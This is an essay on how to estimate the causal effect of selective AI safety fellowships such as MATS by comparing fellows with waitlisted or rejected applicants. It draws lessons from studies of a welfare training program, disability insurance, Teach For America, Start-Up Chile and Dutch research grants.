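Noise in the scores therefore makes the program's effect easier to measure. When reviewers can't predict well who will succeed, they waitlist some strong applicants and admit some weaker ones, much as a lottery would.

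MATS has some evidence on how noisy its selection is. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compares information from MATS applications with mentors' later ratings of their fellows. In three cohorts, with 55 to 67 fellows in each analysis, the application information accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings. MATS summarizes the result as at most about 25%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.5. Two of the three figures are higher than that, but all three probably overstate the true shares. The later models seem to have used as many as nine pieces of information, and nine columns of random numbers would account for about 15% of the variation among 60 people.

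A coding test that MATS used in the same cohorts seems even less informative. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* reports that a randomly chosen accepted applicant would outscore a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But among fellows, the correlations between test scores and mentors' ratings were −0.11, −0.18 and +0.02. MATS recommended dropping the test or giving it less weight.

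### Why results from fellows alone understate what scores predict

All these correlations with performance come from people who got in, so they probably make the scores look less useful than they are. If nearly everyone in a group has a high score, the small differences that remain can't predict much, a problem called range restriction. Suppose a score has a correlation of 0.5 with performance among all applicants, and a program admits the top 10% by that score. The correlation among those admitted would be only about 0.23.

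Selecting on several qualities can reduce the correlation further. An applicant who did badly on MATS's coding test usually needed some other strength to get in, perhaps a good publication record. Fellows with low coding scores may then perform as well as the others even if coding ability helps, and the correlation could fall to zero or below. Three near-zero correlations are therefore weaker evidence for dropping the test than they seem.

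MATS recognized this problem when it compared its composite with results on Anthropic and OpenAI's five-hour test. The correlation was 0.05 among the 87 people who completed the test, but all of them had already passed several rounds of selection. The confidence interval of −0.17 to 0.26 is consistent with a modest relationship even within this group.

Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of performance. Mentors rate domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, but MATS's *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* shows that the four ratings mostly rise and fall together, as they would if each mentor were recording a general impression. Errors in the ratings make applications look less predictive than they are but, unlike errors in selection, don't make the people on the waitlist more similar to the fellows.

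An evaluator could avoid range restriction by also following rejected applicants, to see whether people with lower scores do worse. But only the fellows had the benefit of the program, so the evaluator would have to look at how outcomes change with score separately among fellows and rejected applicants. In a simple correlation across all applicants, the program's benefit would make the scores look more predictive than they are.

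### Two student fellowships

Student effective altruism groups at Yale and the London School of Economics (LSE) tested their selection for introductory fellowships. Yale's group had noticed that some people who barely got in became very involved, so it compared interview scores with later involvement in four cohorts from 2019 and 2020. The correlations were −0.23, 0.10, 0.01 and −0.07. The group concluded that it had no evidence that the last person it admitted was better than the first it rejected, and decided to admit everyone above a basic standard if it had room.

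That was a sensible decision for a program that could expand cheaply, but the data could not show that the interviews were useless. Each cohort had at most 17 fellows. Assuming about 15 in each, the average correlation is −0.05, with a confidence interval from roughly −0.3 to +0.2. Readers also raised range restriction. The group replied that in some terms it had admitted most of the people it interviewed, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If it admitted the top half, a correlation of 0.2 among fellows would correspond to about 0.32 among everyone interviewed.

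LSE's group rejected about 60% of its applicants and got a different result. Its interviews were group discussions of an article and two problems. Fellows who scored one standard deviation higher in the interview later scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher for their contributions to the fellowship's discussions. Most of the written application criteria, including altruism and career prospects, did not predict fellows' overall performance. The sample was small, but the result makes sense because the interview closely resembled what fellows would later do.

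Work tests that resemble research may help MATS's mentors in the same way. If so, the mentors' final rankings predict success better than the application data do, and the fellows differ more from the waitlisted applicants than the composite indicates.

LSE's group also compared accepted and rejected applicants. Accepted applicants were 35% more likely to take part in the group's other activities, but the difference disappeared after the group adjusted for application scores, so it concluded that the fellowship probably had not caused the difference. This is a good example of selection bias, but weak evidence that the fellowship had no effect. The scores largely determined who got in, so adjusting for them left little variation in admission from which to estimate an effect. The group also measured involvement only during the fellowship.

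### Judging junior researchers

Even experienced researchers are unsure about junior candidates. The 2026 audit cited first and second ratings of 60 junior researchers, and the differences between them had a standard deviation of 1.37 points out of ten. If all of that was error, the higher-rated of two candidates one point apart would really be better at most about three times in four. Some of the changes must reflect real improvement or decline, so the ratings were probably more accurate than this.

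*Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*, by AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, gives some reasons why new researchers are hard to evaluate. Even a work trial or a day of interviews gives an employer only a few hours of someone's work to judge. Chan adds that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's doctoral program in AI are expected to spend about ten minutes on each application. People also perform very differently in different jobs, so a mentor who correctly judges someone a poor match for one project may still learn little about how that person's career will go.

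Chan has also spoken to a few people who gave up on AI safety after MATS or a similar program rejected them. People on a waitlist know that a mentor wanted them and may be less discouraged, which is another reason to prefer them as a comparison group.

### Publications as an outcome

Applications seem to predict publications better than they predict mentors' ratings. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used application data from four cohorts to build models that predict which fellows would later publish. When a fellow who published was compared with one who did not, the one who published had the higher predicted chance 72% to 78% of the time. MATS tested the models on the same small samples it had used to build them, so these figures would probably be lower for new fellows. In the two most recent cohorts, reviewers' score for earlier publications was the strongest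 predictor. An evaluator should therefore check whether fellows and people on the waitlist had published equally often before they applied, and adjust for any difference.

MATS has traced publications for 382 fellows, of whom 215 have published at least one paper since the program. Papers are public, so MATS could search for papers by the 63 people on the summer 2026 waitlist in the same way. The results would take time to appear. In the previous cohort, 12 of 87 fellows had published after about six months, compared with 26 of 42 in an earlier cohort after about two years. If MATS kept its waitlists from earlier cohorts, it could start with those.

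## Home health aide training: rejected applicants tested against a randomized control group

If MATS compared its fellows with its waitlist, nobody could check the result, because nobody knows the fellowship's true effect. To measure the error in such comparisons, researchers need a program that admitted people at random and also kept track of the applicants it rejected. In *Program Applicants as a Comparison Group in Evaluating Training Programs*, Bell, Orr and colleagues (1995) used such a program, a job training program from American welfare policy. They estimated its effect using the randomized control group, then again using three other groups of applicants who had not taken part.

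### The program and its applicants

In the 1980s, seven states trained welfare recipients to care for elderly and disabled people at home. Participants received four to six weeks of training, then a subsidized job for up to a year. The typical applicant was a 30-year-old single mother of two who had not finished high school and had earned about $700 in 1984.

Staff chose among the applicants, favoring those with more education and work experience. A lottery then decided which of the accepted applicants got a place. Bell and colleagues studied people who applied between July 1984 and May 1985:

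- 1,573 participants
- 282 no-shows, who won a place but never took it up
- 1,826 controls, whom staff accepted but who lost the lottery
- 931 people whom staff screened out
- 909 people who withdrew before staff had decided

Tax records supplied everyone's earnings up to 1990, about four years after the program ended.

A before-and-after comparison would have greatly overstated the program's effect. Participants' average earnings rose by almost $3,800, from $840 in 1984 to $4,626 in 1988. But Cain, Bell and colleagues (1993), in *Using Data on Applicants to Training Programs to Measure the Program’s Effect*, report that the controls' earnings also rose, from $749 to $3,896. People had applied when they were earning unusually little, and most of the recovery would have happened without the program. The program's effect in 1988, estimated using the lottery, was $583, less than a sixth of the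 rise in participants' earnings.

### How close each comparison came

The table gives the estimated effect on a participant's annual earnings, in dollars. The adjusted figures allow for differences in age, race, education, family, work history, earlier earnings and state, and for how staff had rated each applicant.

| Year | Lottery | Screened out, unadjusted | Screened out, adjusted | Withdrew, adjusted | No-shows, adjusted |
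|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 2,610 | 3,107 | 3,401 | 3,422 | 2,100 |
| 1986 | 1,194 | 1,927 | 1,802 | 2,003 | 1,145 |
| 1987 | 643 | 1,388 | 1,030 | 635 | 916 |
| 1988 | 583 | 1,326 | 1,014 | 800 | 706 |
| 1989 | 394 | 1,138 | 696 | 1,316 | 814 |
| 1990 | 469 | 1,026 | 768 | 2,074 | 867 |

The four years from 1987 matter most because the subsidized jobs had ended by then. Over those years, the simple comparison with screened-out applicants gave an average effect of about $1,220, more than twice the lottery estimate of $520. That error is much smaller than the error in the before-and-after figure, but it is still large.

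The two groups' earnings at the time of application showed little of this error. In 1984, the gap between participants and screened-out applicants was only $158 larger than the lottery's estimate. By 1987, it was $745 larger. Subtracting the initial gap, as a difference-in-differences estimate does, would have removed only about a fifth of the error. Almost everyone was earning very little when they applied, so their earnings were a poor guide to their prospects. Applicants to AI safety programs may pose the same problem. If hardly any of them work in the field yet, the accepted and rejected groups will look alike on that measure even if their prospects are very different.

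The people who withdrew were an even less reliable comparison group. In 1987, the adjusted estimate based on them was within $8 of the lottery's, but by 1990 it was more than four times too high. The unadjusted 1990 estimate, $852, was closer to the lottery's. Bell and colleagues suggest that the recorded differences between the groups had partly offset a larger, unrecorded one, so adjusting for only the recorded differences increased the error.

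No-shows gave the closest estimates overall to those from the randomized control group. The adjusted estimates were too low in 1985 and 1986, probably because some no-shows had stayed away to take a job, and too high from 1987 on.

Bell and colleagues concluded that none of the three groups was an adequate substitute for the randomized controls. Even the best adjusted estimates for the later years were more than 50% too high. The researchers still considered the screened-out applicants and the no-shows promising, and in principle they preferred the screened-out applicants, because an evaluator can record why staff reject someone more easily than why someone loses interest.

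They also expected the comparison with screened-out applicants to improve with time, since staff can probably predict who will succeed immediately more easily than who will succeed ten years later. The adjusted overestimate shrank from $387 in 1987 to $299 in 1990. But the program's effect shrank too, so the estimate went from 60% too high to 64% too high.

This was one test of one program, and its benchmark was imprecise. The lottery estimate averaged $517 for 1987 to 1990, with a 95% confidence interval from about $120 to $910. The adjusted estimate from screened-out applicants, $890, falls just inside that range. The errors could therefore have been much smaller or larger than they appear.

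Whether an error of this size matters depends on the decision. If the program had to raise earnings by $300 a year to be worth funding, both $517 and $890 would justify it, and if it had to raise them by $1,500, neither would. The two estimates lead to different decisions only when the threshold lies between them. Bell and colleagues put the break-even point at around $1,200 a year. The unadjusted estimate exceeded that in 1987 and 1988, so a government relying on it could have continued a program that the lottery results suggested was not paying for itself. The adjusted estimate was below it in all four years.

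### What the staff ratings added

Intake workers rated applicants from 1 (excellent) to 4 (poor) on their potential as home health aides. If the rating reflects everything staff considered, accepted and rejected applicants with the same rating should have similar prospects, and comparing them removes the bias that staff introduced.

The ratings helped only a little. From 1987 to 1990, the unadjusted comparison with screened-out applicants overstated the effect by about $700 a year. Adjusting for background characteristics reduced the error to $460, and adding the ratings reduced it further to $355.

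This was a weak test of the idea because staff had recorded no rating for 36% of the people they screened out, and the scale had only four values. The ratings also didn't match the decisions closely. Among people with a rating, staff had rated 44% of those they screened out as good or excellent, and 14% of participants as fair or poor.

Such exceptions can help or harm a comparison. If some intake workers were stricter than others, two similar applicants could get different decisions by luck, which is what an evaluator wants. But if staff turned down a highly rated applicant because of something they hadn't recorded, adjusting for the rating can't correct for it. Bell and colleagues could not tell which had happened, because the forms didn't identify the intake worker.

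They recommended rating every applicant early in the process on a scale of about ten points, and recording who gave each rating. A fellowship could easily do all of this. Adjusting for MATS's composite score alone would probably leave some of the bias, because the score doesn't include mentors' work tests and interviews.

### Using a biased comparison as a limit

The comparison with screened-out applicants overstated the program's effect every year because staff had picked people with better prospects. An evaluator who was sure in advance that the comparison would overstate the effect could have correctly concluded that the effect in 1988 was at most about $1,326, subject to sampling error.

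The economist John Bound had already used rejected applicants in this way. Social Security Disability Insurance pays Americans whose health prevents them from working. As the program grew, older men's labor force participation fell, and some economists blamed the program for the entire decline. In *The Health and Earnings of Rejected Disability Insurance Applicants* (1989), Bound asked how many of the men receiving benefits would have worked without them.

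Bound looked at men aged 45 and over whose applications had failed. In surveys from 1972 and 1978, only 45% and 40% of them had worked at any time in the previous year. These men were healthier than those who received benefits. Of the men who applied in 1967, 14% of those rejected had died by 1973, compared with 40% of those accepted. The sicker men would presumably have worked no more than the healthier ones, so Bound concluded that fewer than half of the men on benefits would otherwise have been working. The insurance could explain at most about 40% of the fall in labor force participation among men aged 45 to 54, and about a quarter among those aged 55 to 64.

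Bound needed to know only which group was healthier, because the claim in dispute was far above the limit. He did not have to estimate how much healthier the accepted men would have needed to be to work as much as the rejected ones.

### The objections to Bound's limit

The limit fails if something other than health made the rejected men work less. Bound considered a case in which the only applicants are men who are seriously ill and men who are tired of working. Accurate medical screening would accept the first group and reject the second, so the rejected men would be healthier but less inclined to work. Bound found some sign of this in the 1972 survey, where the typical rejected man had worked about a year less than the typical accepted man in the ten years before applying. Bound thought the difference in health was large enough to outweigh this.

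Later evidence suggests that the upper limit doesn't always hold. *Does Disability Insurance Receipt Discourage Work?* (Maestas, Mullen and Strand, 2013) describes a 2008 study by Chen and van der Klaauw of applicants whose cases depended on age, education and work experience as well as health. Chen and van der Klaauw used age cutoffs in the rules to estimate the effect of being accepted, and their estimates were consistently above the limit.

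The economist Donald Parsons raised a different objection in 1991. Applicants have to show that they aren't working, and those who appeal have to stay out of work while they wait. Applying may therefore damage their chances of finding a job, in which case rejected men work less than if they had never applied. Bound had partly anticipated this objection. Among rejected men who neither appealed nor successfully reapplied, 42% worked at some time in 1972, compared with 36% of all rejected men. That difference is too small to support the claim that nearly everyone on benefits would otherwise be working, but it doesn't rule out lasting harm from applying.

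Singleton (2012), in *Earnings of Rejected Applicants to the Social Security Disability Insurance Program*, gave more weight to rejected applicants who resembled the accepted ones and found that the limit on earnings hardly changed. *The Employment Effects of Social Security Disability Insurance* (2008) confirmed Bound's finding for older men but found that younger rejected applicants work a substantial amount, which makes the limit for younger applicants much higher and therefore less informative.

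Maestas and colleagues estimated the effect itself rather than only setting a limit on its size. Government offices assign most applications to the next available examiner, and some examiners are stricter than others. For the 23% of applicants whose outcome depended on the examiner, benefits reduced employment by 28 percentage points. The effect ranged from zero for the most severely impaired to 50 points for the least impaired. A fellowship that assigns applications to reviewers at random could use the same method if it records who reviewed each application and some reviewers admit far more people than others.

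### A limit for selective fellowships

When a fellowship admits the applicants most likely to succeed, selection bias is positive, so the gap between admitted and rejected applicants is an upper limit on the program's effect. In the invented fellowship used earlier, that limit is 20 percentage points when admitted applicants are compared with all rejected applicants, and 5 when they are compared with near-misses.

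An upper limit on the effect also sets a minimum cost per additional person in the field. If the fellowship spends $50,000 on each fellow and adds at most 5 points to their chance of working in the field, each additional person costs at least $1 million. A funder willing to pay only $300,000 per additional person could decide against it without knowing the true effect. The same reasoning can't show that a program is worth funding, because even a 40-point gap between accepted and rejected applicants is compatible with no effect.

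Small samples weaken the limit. With 30 fellows and 60 near-misses, the 95% confidence interval around that 5-point gap would reach up to about 27 points. An evaluator should use 27 points as the limit, which lowers the minimum cost to about $190,000.

The most serious danger for fellowships resembles Bound's example of the ill and the tired. Some people apply because they are strong researchers looking for an interesting field, and others because they are determined to work on AI safety despite a modest record. A fellowship that selects for research ability will reject many of the determined applicants, who may keep applying for jobs until they get one. Suppose 55% of them enter the field, while the fellowship raises the share of admitted researchers who do so from 50% to 60%. The gap between the groups is then 5 points, but the true effect is 10. The limit is safer when the outcome resembles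 what reviewers select for, such as published research, than when it is a job in the field. Asking all applicants about their career plans before the decision would help show whether the rejected group is more committed.

Parsons's objection has the opposite implication here. If rejection discourages applicants, the gap between accepted and rejected applicants widens, so the upper limit still holds but is looser. If rejected applicants train elsewhere or get help from the fellowship that rejected them, the gap narrows and the upper limit can be wrong.

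Some programs could also find a lower limit on their effect. Bell and colleagues describe a 1989 study of vocational rehabilitation, which helps disabled people return to work. The study proposed comparing participants both with applicants rejected as too disabled to benefit and with applicants rejected as not disabled enough. The first comparison should overstate the effect and the second should understate it. ML4Good, which rejects some bootcamp applicants as overqualified, could try something similar if it rejects enough underqualified and overqualified applicants and records the reason for each rejection.

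## Teach For America and Start-Up Chile: selective programs studied at the admission cutoff

Staff in the home health aide program rated applicants on a four-point scale, which was too coarse to correct for how they had chosen people. Teach For America and Start-Up Chile gave applicants much finer scores and relied on them heavily when deciding whom to admit. Researchers could therefore use regression discontinuity to compare applicants just above and just below a cutoff. Both programs are also more like AI safety fellowships, because they are selective, take people in cohorts for a fixed period, and aim to change what those people do afterward.

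### How Teach For America chose its teachers

Teach For America is an American nonprofit that recruits recent graduates to teach for two years in schools in poor areas. In 2010, more than 46,000 people applied for just over 4,000 places. The organization hopes that its alumni will keep working to reduce educational inequality afterward.

From 2007, Teach For America combined each finalist's interview scores into one number to predict how effective that person would be in the classroom. Interviewers gave their scores months before the organization knew how many places it would have, so the admission cutoff had not yet been set. They could still favor a candidate, but they could not choose scores to put that candidate just above the cutoff.

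In *The Impact of Voluntary Youth Service on Future Outcomes*, Dobbie and Fryer (2015) studied the 7,368 people who reached the final interview that year, of whom 2,573 went on to teach. Teach For America had no official cutoff and used the scores as a guide until it had filled its places. Dobbie and Fryer therefore estimated the cutoff from the data, testing every possible cutoff in small steps and keeping the one that best predicted who received an offer. Because they used only offers to choose it, and not later careers, the search could not bias the results toward a large effect.

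At that score, the chance of an offer jumped by 42 percentage points and the chance of completing the two years by 36. The jumps were well short of 100 points because staff reread borderline applications and about a fifth of people with offers turned them down.

On the second reading, staff presumably picked the borderline applicants they found more promising, so simply comparing those who got in with those who didn't would have been biased. Dobbie and Fryer instead compared everyone just above the cutoff with everyone just below it, regardless of the final decision. One to two years after the cohort finished teaching, people just above the cutoff were 15.4 percentage points more likely to work in education. Dividing this by the 35.5-point jump in participation at the cutoff gives a 43-point effect of participating, for people whose participation depended on the cutoff.

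Two standard checks showed no serious problems. The number of applicants did not jump at the cutoff. Respondents just above it had slightly lower college grades and higher critical-thinking scores than those just below, but two differences in 13 comparisons could easily be due to chance.

### A large effect on careers

The 43-point effect is very large, though its 95% confidence interval runs from 17 to 69. The effect on working in a school was 37 points, with a similar margin of error.

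A plain comparison would have given almost the same answer as the cutoff estimate. Among people who answered the survey, 62% of alumni worked in education, compared with 24% of everyone else, a gap of 38 points. In the home health aide program, the plain comparison with rejected applicants gave more than twice the true effect. Teach For America may have had less selection bias because it chose people for their promise as teachers, and promising teachers don't necessarily want a career in education. But the cutoff estimate is so imprecise that the agreement could be luck. If the true effect was 17 points, the plain comparison gave more than twice the true effect here too.

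Teach For America also had an advantage over AI safety fellowships because it gave people the job that later counted as success. Someone who stayed at the same school for a third year would count as working in education, and staying in a job is easier than finding one. An AI safety fellow usually has to look for work when the fellowship ends. Dobbie and Fryer found no significant effect on whether people wanted to work in education in the future, but the estimate was 16 points with a standard error of 14, so the effect could still have been substantial.

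Older cohorts give some evidence that the career effect lasted. From 2003 to 2006, Teach For America admitted people who met any one of six combinations of minimum scores. One combination required top marks for perseverance and organizational ability and acceptable marks for everything else. Dobbie and Fryer found that, in every cohort, people with a qualifying combination had different careers from what their separate marks would predict, up to about five years after teaching. This method could suit an AI safety program that admits people by a checklist. The evidence from this study is weaker, though, because applicants who qualified were about 10 percentage points more likely to answer the survey, and people still working in education may have been the most eager to reply.

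### Effects on beliefs

The largest effects Dobbie and Fryer found were on beliefs about education. Taking part raised an index of these beliefs by 1.3 standard deviations. Participants became 36 percentage points more likely to think that the achievement gap between groups of students is solvable, and 38 percentage points more likely to call teachers the most important influence on how well students do.

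Some of these figures are probably too high. Among respondents below the cutoff, 53% strongly disagreed that teachers can do little to make sure most students achieve. Adding the estimated effect of 65 points gives 118%. An effect that large is possible only if the applicants whose places depended on the cutoff had started well below 53%.

The study found no significant change in its index of political beliefs, but the confidence interval ran from −0.3 to 0.8 standard deviations, so the study could easily have missed a real effect.

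In a later and much larger study, *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?*, Mo and Conn (2018) surveyed finalists from 2007 to 2015. Their main analysis covered the cohorts up to 2013, whose participants had finished teaching. These cohorts included 91,752 people with working email addresses. Passing the cutoff raised the chance of admission by 29 percentage points and the chance of taking part by 25.

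Participants became more critical of American society. On 100-point scales, their support for the political system fell by 10 points and their agreement that poor students have the same educational opportunities as rich ones fell by 11. Their racial resentment score, which reflects how much people blame Black Americans for their own disadvantages, fell by 13. Participants did not feel closer to Christians or the elderly. Mo and Conn had included these two groups because teaching in these schools should not affect how people feel about them.

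The sizes of the effects are less certain than their directions. The online appendix to *When Do the Advantaged See the Disadvantages of Others?* repeats the analysis with applicants from twice as wide a range of scores. Most of the effects remain significant but shrink, some by half. Support for the political system, for instance, falls by 5 points instead of 10. It isn't clear which range is the better choice.

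Both studies also used a timed sorting task meant to detect unconscious racial bias. Dobbie and Fryer found that taking part reduced bias by 0.8 standard deviations. Mo and Conn's estimate works out to about 0.3, which was not significant at the usual 5% threshold. The tests differed slightly, with one using Black and white faces and the other lighter and darker skin. Even so, the drop is what one would expect if Dobbie and Fryer's smaller study had overestimated the effect by chance, as the Center for Applied Rationality's trial with 32 people may have done.

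Mo and Conn added a check that a fellowship could easily copy. They surveyed people who had started teaching only a few months earlier and compared them with applicants from the same year who had not joined. If the cutoff had separated people who already held different beliefs, the two groups should have differed on this survey. No difference was significant, and on 24 of 26 questions the estimate was either closer to zero than the one for people who had finished the program or had the opposite sign. The group was small, so the check is only suggestive.

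Mo and Conn did not estimate an effect on careers, but they found that over a third of non-participants had worked in education since 2007. Many people whom Teach For America turned away therefore entered the field by another route. If a program keeps its scores, researchers can use them later to study new questions. For example, Conn, Lovison and Mo (2022), in *How Teach For America Affects Beliefs About Education*, used applicants from the same years to study opinions on education policy.

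### Getting rejected applicants to answer

In both studies, most applicants did not answer the survey. Dobbie and Fryer first sent up to three emails and offered a lottery for $5,000, after which 39% of alumni and 14% of non-alumni started the survey. They then telephoned the non-alumni, first with a recorded message and then with live callers, which raised that group's response rate to 27%. On 19 of 21 outcomes, non-alumni who answered only after a call did not differ significantly from those who had replied to the emails. This is weak evidence that those who never answered may be similar too.

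The final response rate was 40% for alumni and 27% for the rest. For a study at the cutoff, it matters more whether response rates jump there. Dobbie and Fryer estimated that taking part lowered a person's chance of responding by 1 percentage point, but the confidence interval runs from −20 to 18 points, so the check can't rule out an effect as large as the whole 13-point gap.

Mo and Conn's version is more convincing. They used the email addresses from people's applications, even though Teach For America had newer ones for its alumni, so alumni were no easier to contact than rejected applicants. About 34% of alumni and 24% of the others started the survey, but at the cutoff the response rates differed by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

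### Start-Up Chile's first cutoff: cash and office space

Start-Up Chile is a business accelerator, a program that helps young companies grow over a fixed term. The Chilean government launched it in 2010 to attract entrepreneurs from around the world. Each cohort has about 100 companies. Each company receives roughly $40,000 and shared office space for six months, and gives up no ownership in return. After two months, participants can compete for a place in a smaller group that also gets intensive mentoring.

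*The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance* (Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee, 2018) studied the two selections separately. Leatherbee sat on the program's advisory board at the time.

The first selection covered 3,258 applicants in seven cohorts, of whom 616 took part. Three to five randomly assigned judges scored each application, and a contractor ranked the companies by their average score. The government had already fixed the number of places, so the cutoff was known, but no judge could see where a company would rank. Officials sometimes departed from the ranking to favor companies at an earlier stage, and some companies declined their places. Crossing the cutoff therefore raised the chance of taking part by only 17 to 30 percentage points, depending on which applicants the researchers included and how they modeled the ranking.

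Most applicants did not appear in standard business databases, and only 9% answered a survey. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee therefore looked up all 3,258 on Facebook, LinkedIn and CB Insights, a database of company funding.

Participants were 6 percentage points more likely than non-participants to have raised money from professional investors, and 31 points more likely to still be operating. But at the cutoff, none of the differences was significant at the 5% level. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee found no evidence that cash and office space on their own helped companies.

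That is correct, but they also had little evidence against a benefit. Only 2.6% of applicants had raised money from professional investors, and even the most precise version of the cutoff analysis could reliably detect only effects of about 20 points or more. For survival, the estimates that used all applicants ranged from 20 to 43 points, compared with a plain gap of 31 points. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee argue that most versions of their analysis had enough statistical power, but this is hard to reconcile with standard errors of 17 points or more for survival. The money and the desk could have had no benefit or a substantial one.

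### The second cutoff: intensive mentoring

In the last four cohorts, 276 companies gave five-minute pitches to a panel of judges, and the program chose 59 for what Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee call its entrepreneurship school. The founders of those 59 had half-hour meetings each month with staff, other founders and industry experts to set goals and report on their progress. They also represented the program at public events, met prominent visitors such as Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and appeared on the program's website.

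This selection had no official cutoff. But staff told the researchers that they generally rejected companies scoring below 3.6 out of 5, and the records are consistent with this. Of the 77 companies that scored between 3.1 and 3.5, 8% got in, compared with 54% of the 54 that scored between 3.6 and 4.0. After accounting for the general rise in admission rates with score, the jump at 3.6 was 52 percentage points.

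Mentoring raised the chance of finding professional investors by an estimated 21 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −2 to 44. Restricting the analysis to companies closer to the cutoff gave estimates of 25 and 31 points. In a separate survey, which 72% of the program's participants answered, mentoring raised the chance of finding any outside money by an estimated 46 points. Nearer the cutoff, that estimate fell to between 22 and 24 points and was no longer statistically significant. All the estimates are positive, which is moderate evidence that mentoring helped companies raise money. It had no detectable effect on whether they survived.

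Companies just above the cutoff had also been more likely to raise money before they joined. Most of that earlier money came from friends and family, and adjusting for it hardly changed the results.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee also report that mentoring tripled the average amount companies raised, from $37,000 to $112,000. This figure is doubtful because their estimate is a difference of 3 in the natural logarithm of the amount, which would normally mean a twentyfold increase. Most companies had raised nothing, and logarithms work badly when so many values are zero. The effect on whether a company raised any money is easier to interpret.

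### What two cutoffs can separate

Companies above Start-Up Chile's first cutoff got cash and an office, while those below it got nothing. Companies on both sides of the second cutoff had cash and an office, but only those above it were likely to get mentoring. An effect at the second cutoff but not at the first would suggest that mentoring was the part of the program that mattered.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee draw roughly that conclusion and advise accelerators to spend more on combining funding with mentoring. The data support the conclusion only weakly, because a significant effect and an insignificant one are not necessarily different. For finding investors, one of the more precise estimates at the first cutoff was 4 points, compared with 21 at the second. The 17-point difference has a standard error of about 14, so chance could easily have produced it.

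The two cutoffs also involve different companies. Companies near the second cutoff had already beaten most other applicants, and they might have made better use of cash than companies near the first. Adding the two estimates would therefore not give the effect of the whole program on any one group of companies.

Companies that crossed the first cutoff also had a chance of receiving mentoring later. About 80% of participants entered the pitch competition and about 20% of those won, so roughly 16% of participants received mentoring. If mentoring raised the chance of finding investors by 21 percentage points, it would add about 3 points to the apparent effect of cash and office space. The researchers got similar results when they left out the mentored companies, but this removes some of the strongest participants from one side of the comparison.

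Founders who passed the second cutoff received advice, deadlines, introductions and publicity together, and an investor may have backed a company simply because it had won the competition. Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee say their study cannot separate these explanations.

An AI safety fellowship also combines several benefits. MATS gives its fellows a stipend, housing, a computing budget, a mentor and a name that employers recognize. To separate such benefits, a fellowship could add them one at a time as scores rise. Suppose it scored applicants from 0 to 100 and used these rules:

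| Score | What the applicant receives |
|---|---|
| 60 to 69 | A public listing as a finalist |
| 70 to 79 | The listing and a stipend for independent research |
| 80 to 89 | The listing, the stipend and a desk in a shared office |
| 90 or above | All of these and a mentor |

A jump in later career outcomes at 60 would show the value of prestige, because nothing else changes there. A jump at 70 would show what the stipend adds, one at 80 the office, and one at 90 the mentor. The jump at 90 would still include some prestige if employers recognize the mentor's name. It would include more if the fellowship also gave people a grander title at 90.

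Each cutoff needs enough applicants who score near it, and few people would score around 90. A fellowship could learn more from the same number of people by admitting fellows as usual and then using a lottery to give half of them an extra, such as a desk in the office or a larger stipend. Nobody would lose a place, and this would avoid the main objection to lotteries at MATS, that mentors would have to accept fellows they didn't want. The lottery would show which extras are worth paying for, but not what the fellowship as a whole achieves.

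### How AI safety programs compare

The table compares these selections with the clearest numerical cutoff in MATS's records, which was on the composite score used to decide which empirical-track applicants reached the final stage.

| Selection | Applicants | Rise in participation at the cutoff | Outcome data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teach For America, 2007 | 7,368 | 36 points | Survey, 31% answered |
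| Teach For America, 2007–2013 | 91,752 | 25 points | Survey, 27% started it |
| Start-Up Chile, cash and office | 3,258 | 17 to 30 points | Web search for all applicants |
| Start-Up Chile, mentoring | 276 | 34 to 52 points | Web search, and a survey of participants |
| MATS empirical track, summer 2026 | 1,683 | About 7 points (offers) | None published for rejected applicants |

MATS attracts enough applicants in a year or two to match Start-Up Chile, but scoring above its cutoff raises an applicant's chance of admission by much less. The sample a study needs is inversely proportional to the square of that jump, so with a jump of 7 points instead of 36, researchers would need about 26 times as many applicants for the same precision. Mentors make the final choice at MATS, but programs whose own staff choose participants could come closer to Teach For America's arrangement by giving every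 finalist one overall score and rarely departing from it.

Start-Up Chile's mentoring selection shows how much a sharp cutoff can make up for a small sample. With 276 companies, the standard error of the estimated effect on finding investors was 12 points, not much worse than the 7 to 14 points at the first cutoff, which had 12 times as many applicants.

Outcomes should be easier to observe in AI safety than in either program. Beliefs have to be measured by survey, and online records of young companies are unreliable. When Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee compared their web searches with their surveys, the measures of funding correlated at only 0.04 to 0.34, partly because the survey figures included money from family. An evaluator can find most AI safety researchers' jobs and papers without asking them, although independent researchers living on grants may be harder to trace.

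Substitution is likely to be a bigger problem in AI safety. Only 2% of the companies that Start-Up Chile rejected got funding from another accelerator, whereas applicants whom MATS rejects can apply to several other fellowships within months.

The Teach For America study's clear result on careers depended on consistent scoring, admission decisions that largely followed the scores, thousands of applicants in a single year, and a large effect. With 2,300 respondents, Dobbie and Fryer's standard error for working in education was 13 percentage points, so they could reliably detect only an effect of about 37 points or more. If an AI safety fellowship raised its fellows' chances of working in the field by 10 percentage points, a study with the same precision would have about a one in eight chance of finding a statistically significant effect.

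## Research grants: what happens to those who just miss

The researchers who studied Teach For America and Start-Up Chile compared admission with rejection, not with never having applied. Rejection can itself change a career, because some people give up and others work harder. The best evidence on the effects of rejection comes from research funders, which score thousands of applicants and can trace their later grants and papers without surveys.

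### Early-career grants in the Netherlands

The Dutch research council, NWO, awards Veni grants of €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a doctorate. The same researchers can later compete for a mid-career grant, the Vidi, worth up to €800,000. NWO funds strictly by score, so every Veni winner outscores every loser in the same competition. *The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) compared the two lowest-ranked winners with the two highest-ranked losers.

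Twenty-six percent of the narrow winners later won a Vidi, compared with 10% of the narrow losers. After eight years, the winners had received more than twice as much money from major Dutch and European grants as the losers, a difference of about €180,000, not counting the Veni itself. By 2018, 28% of the narrow winners were full professors, compared with 19% of the narrow losers.

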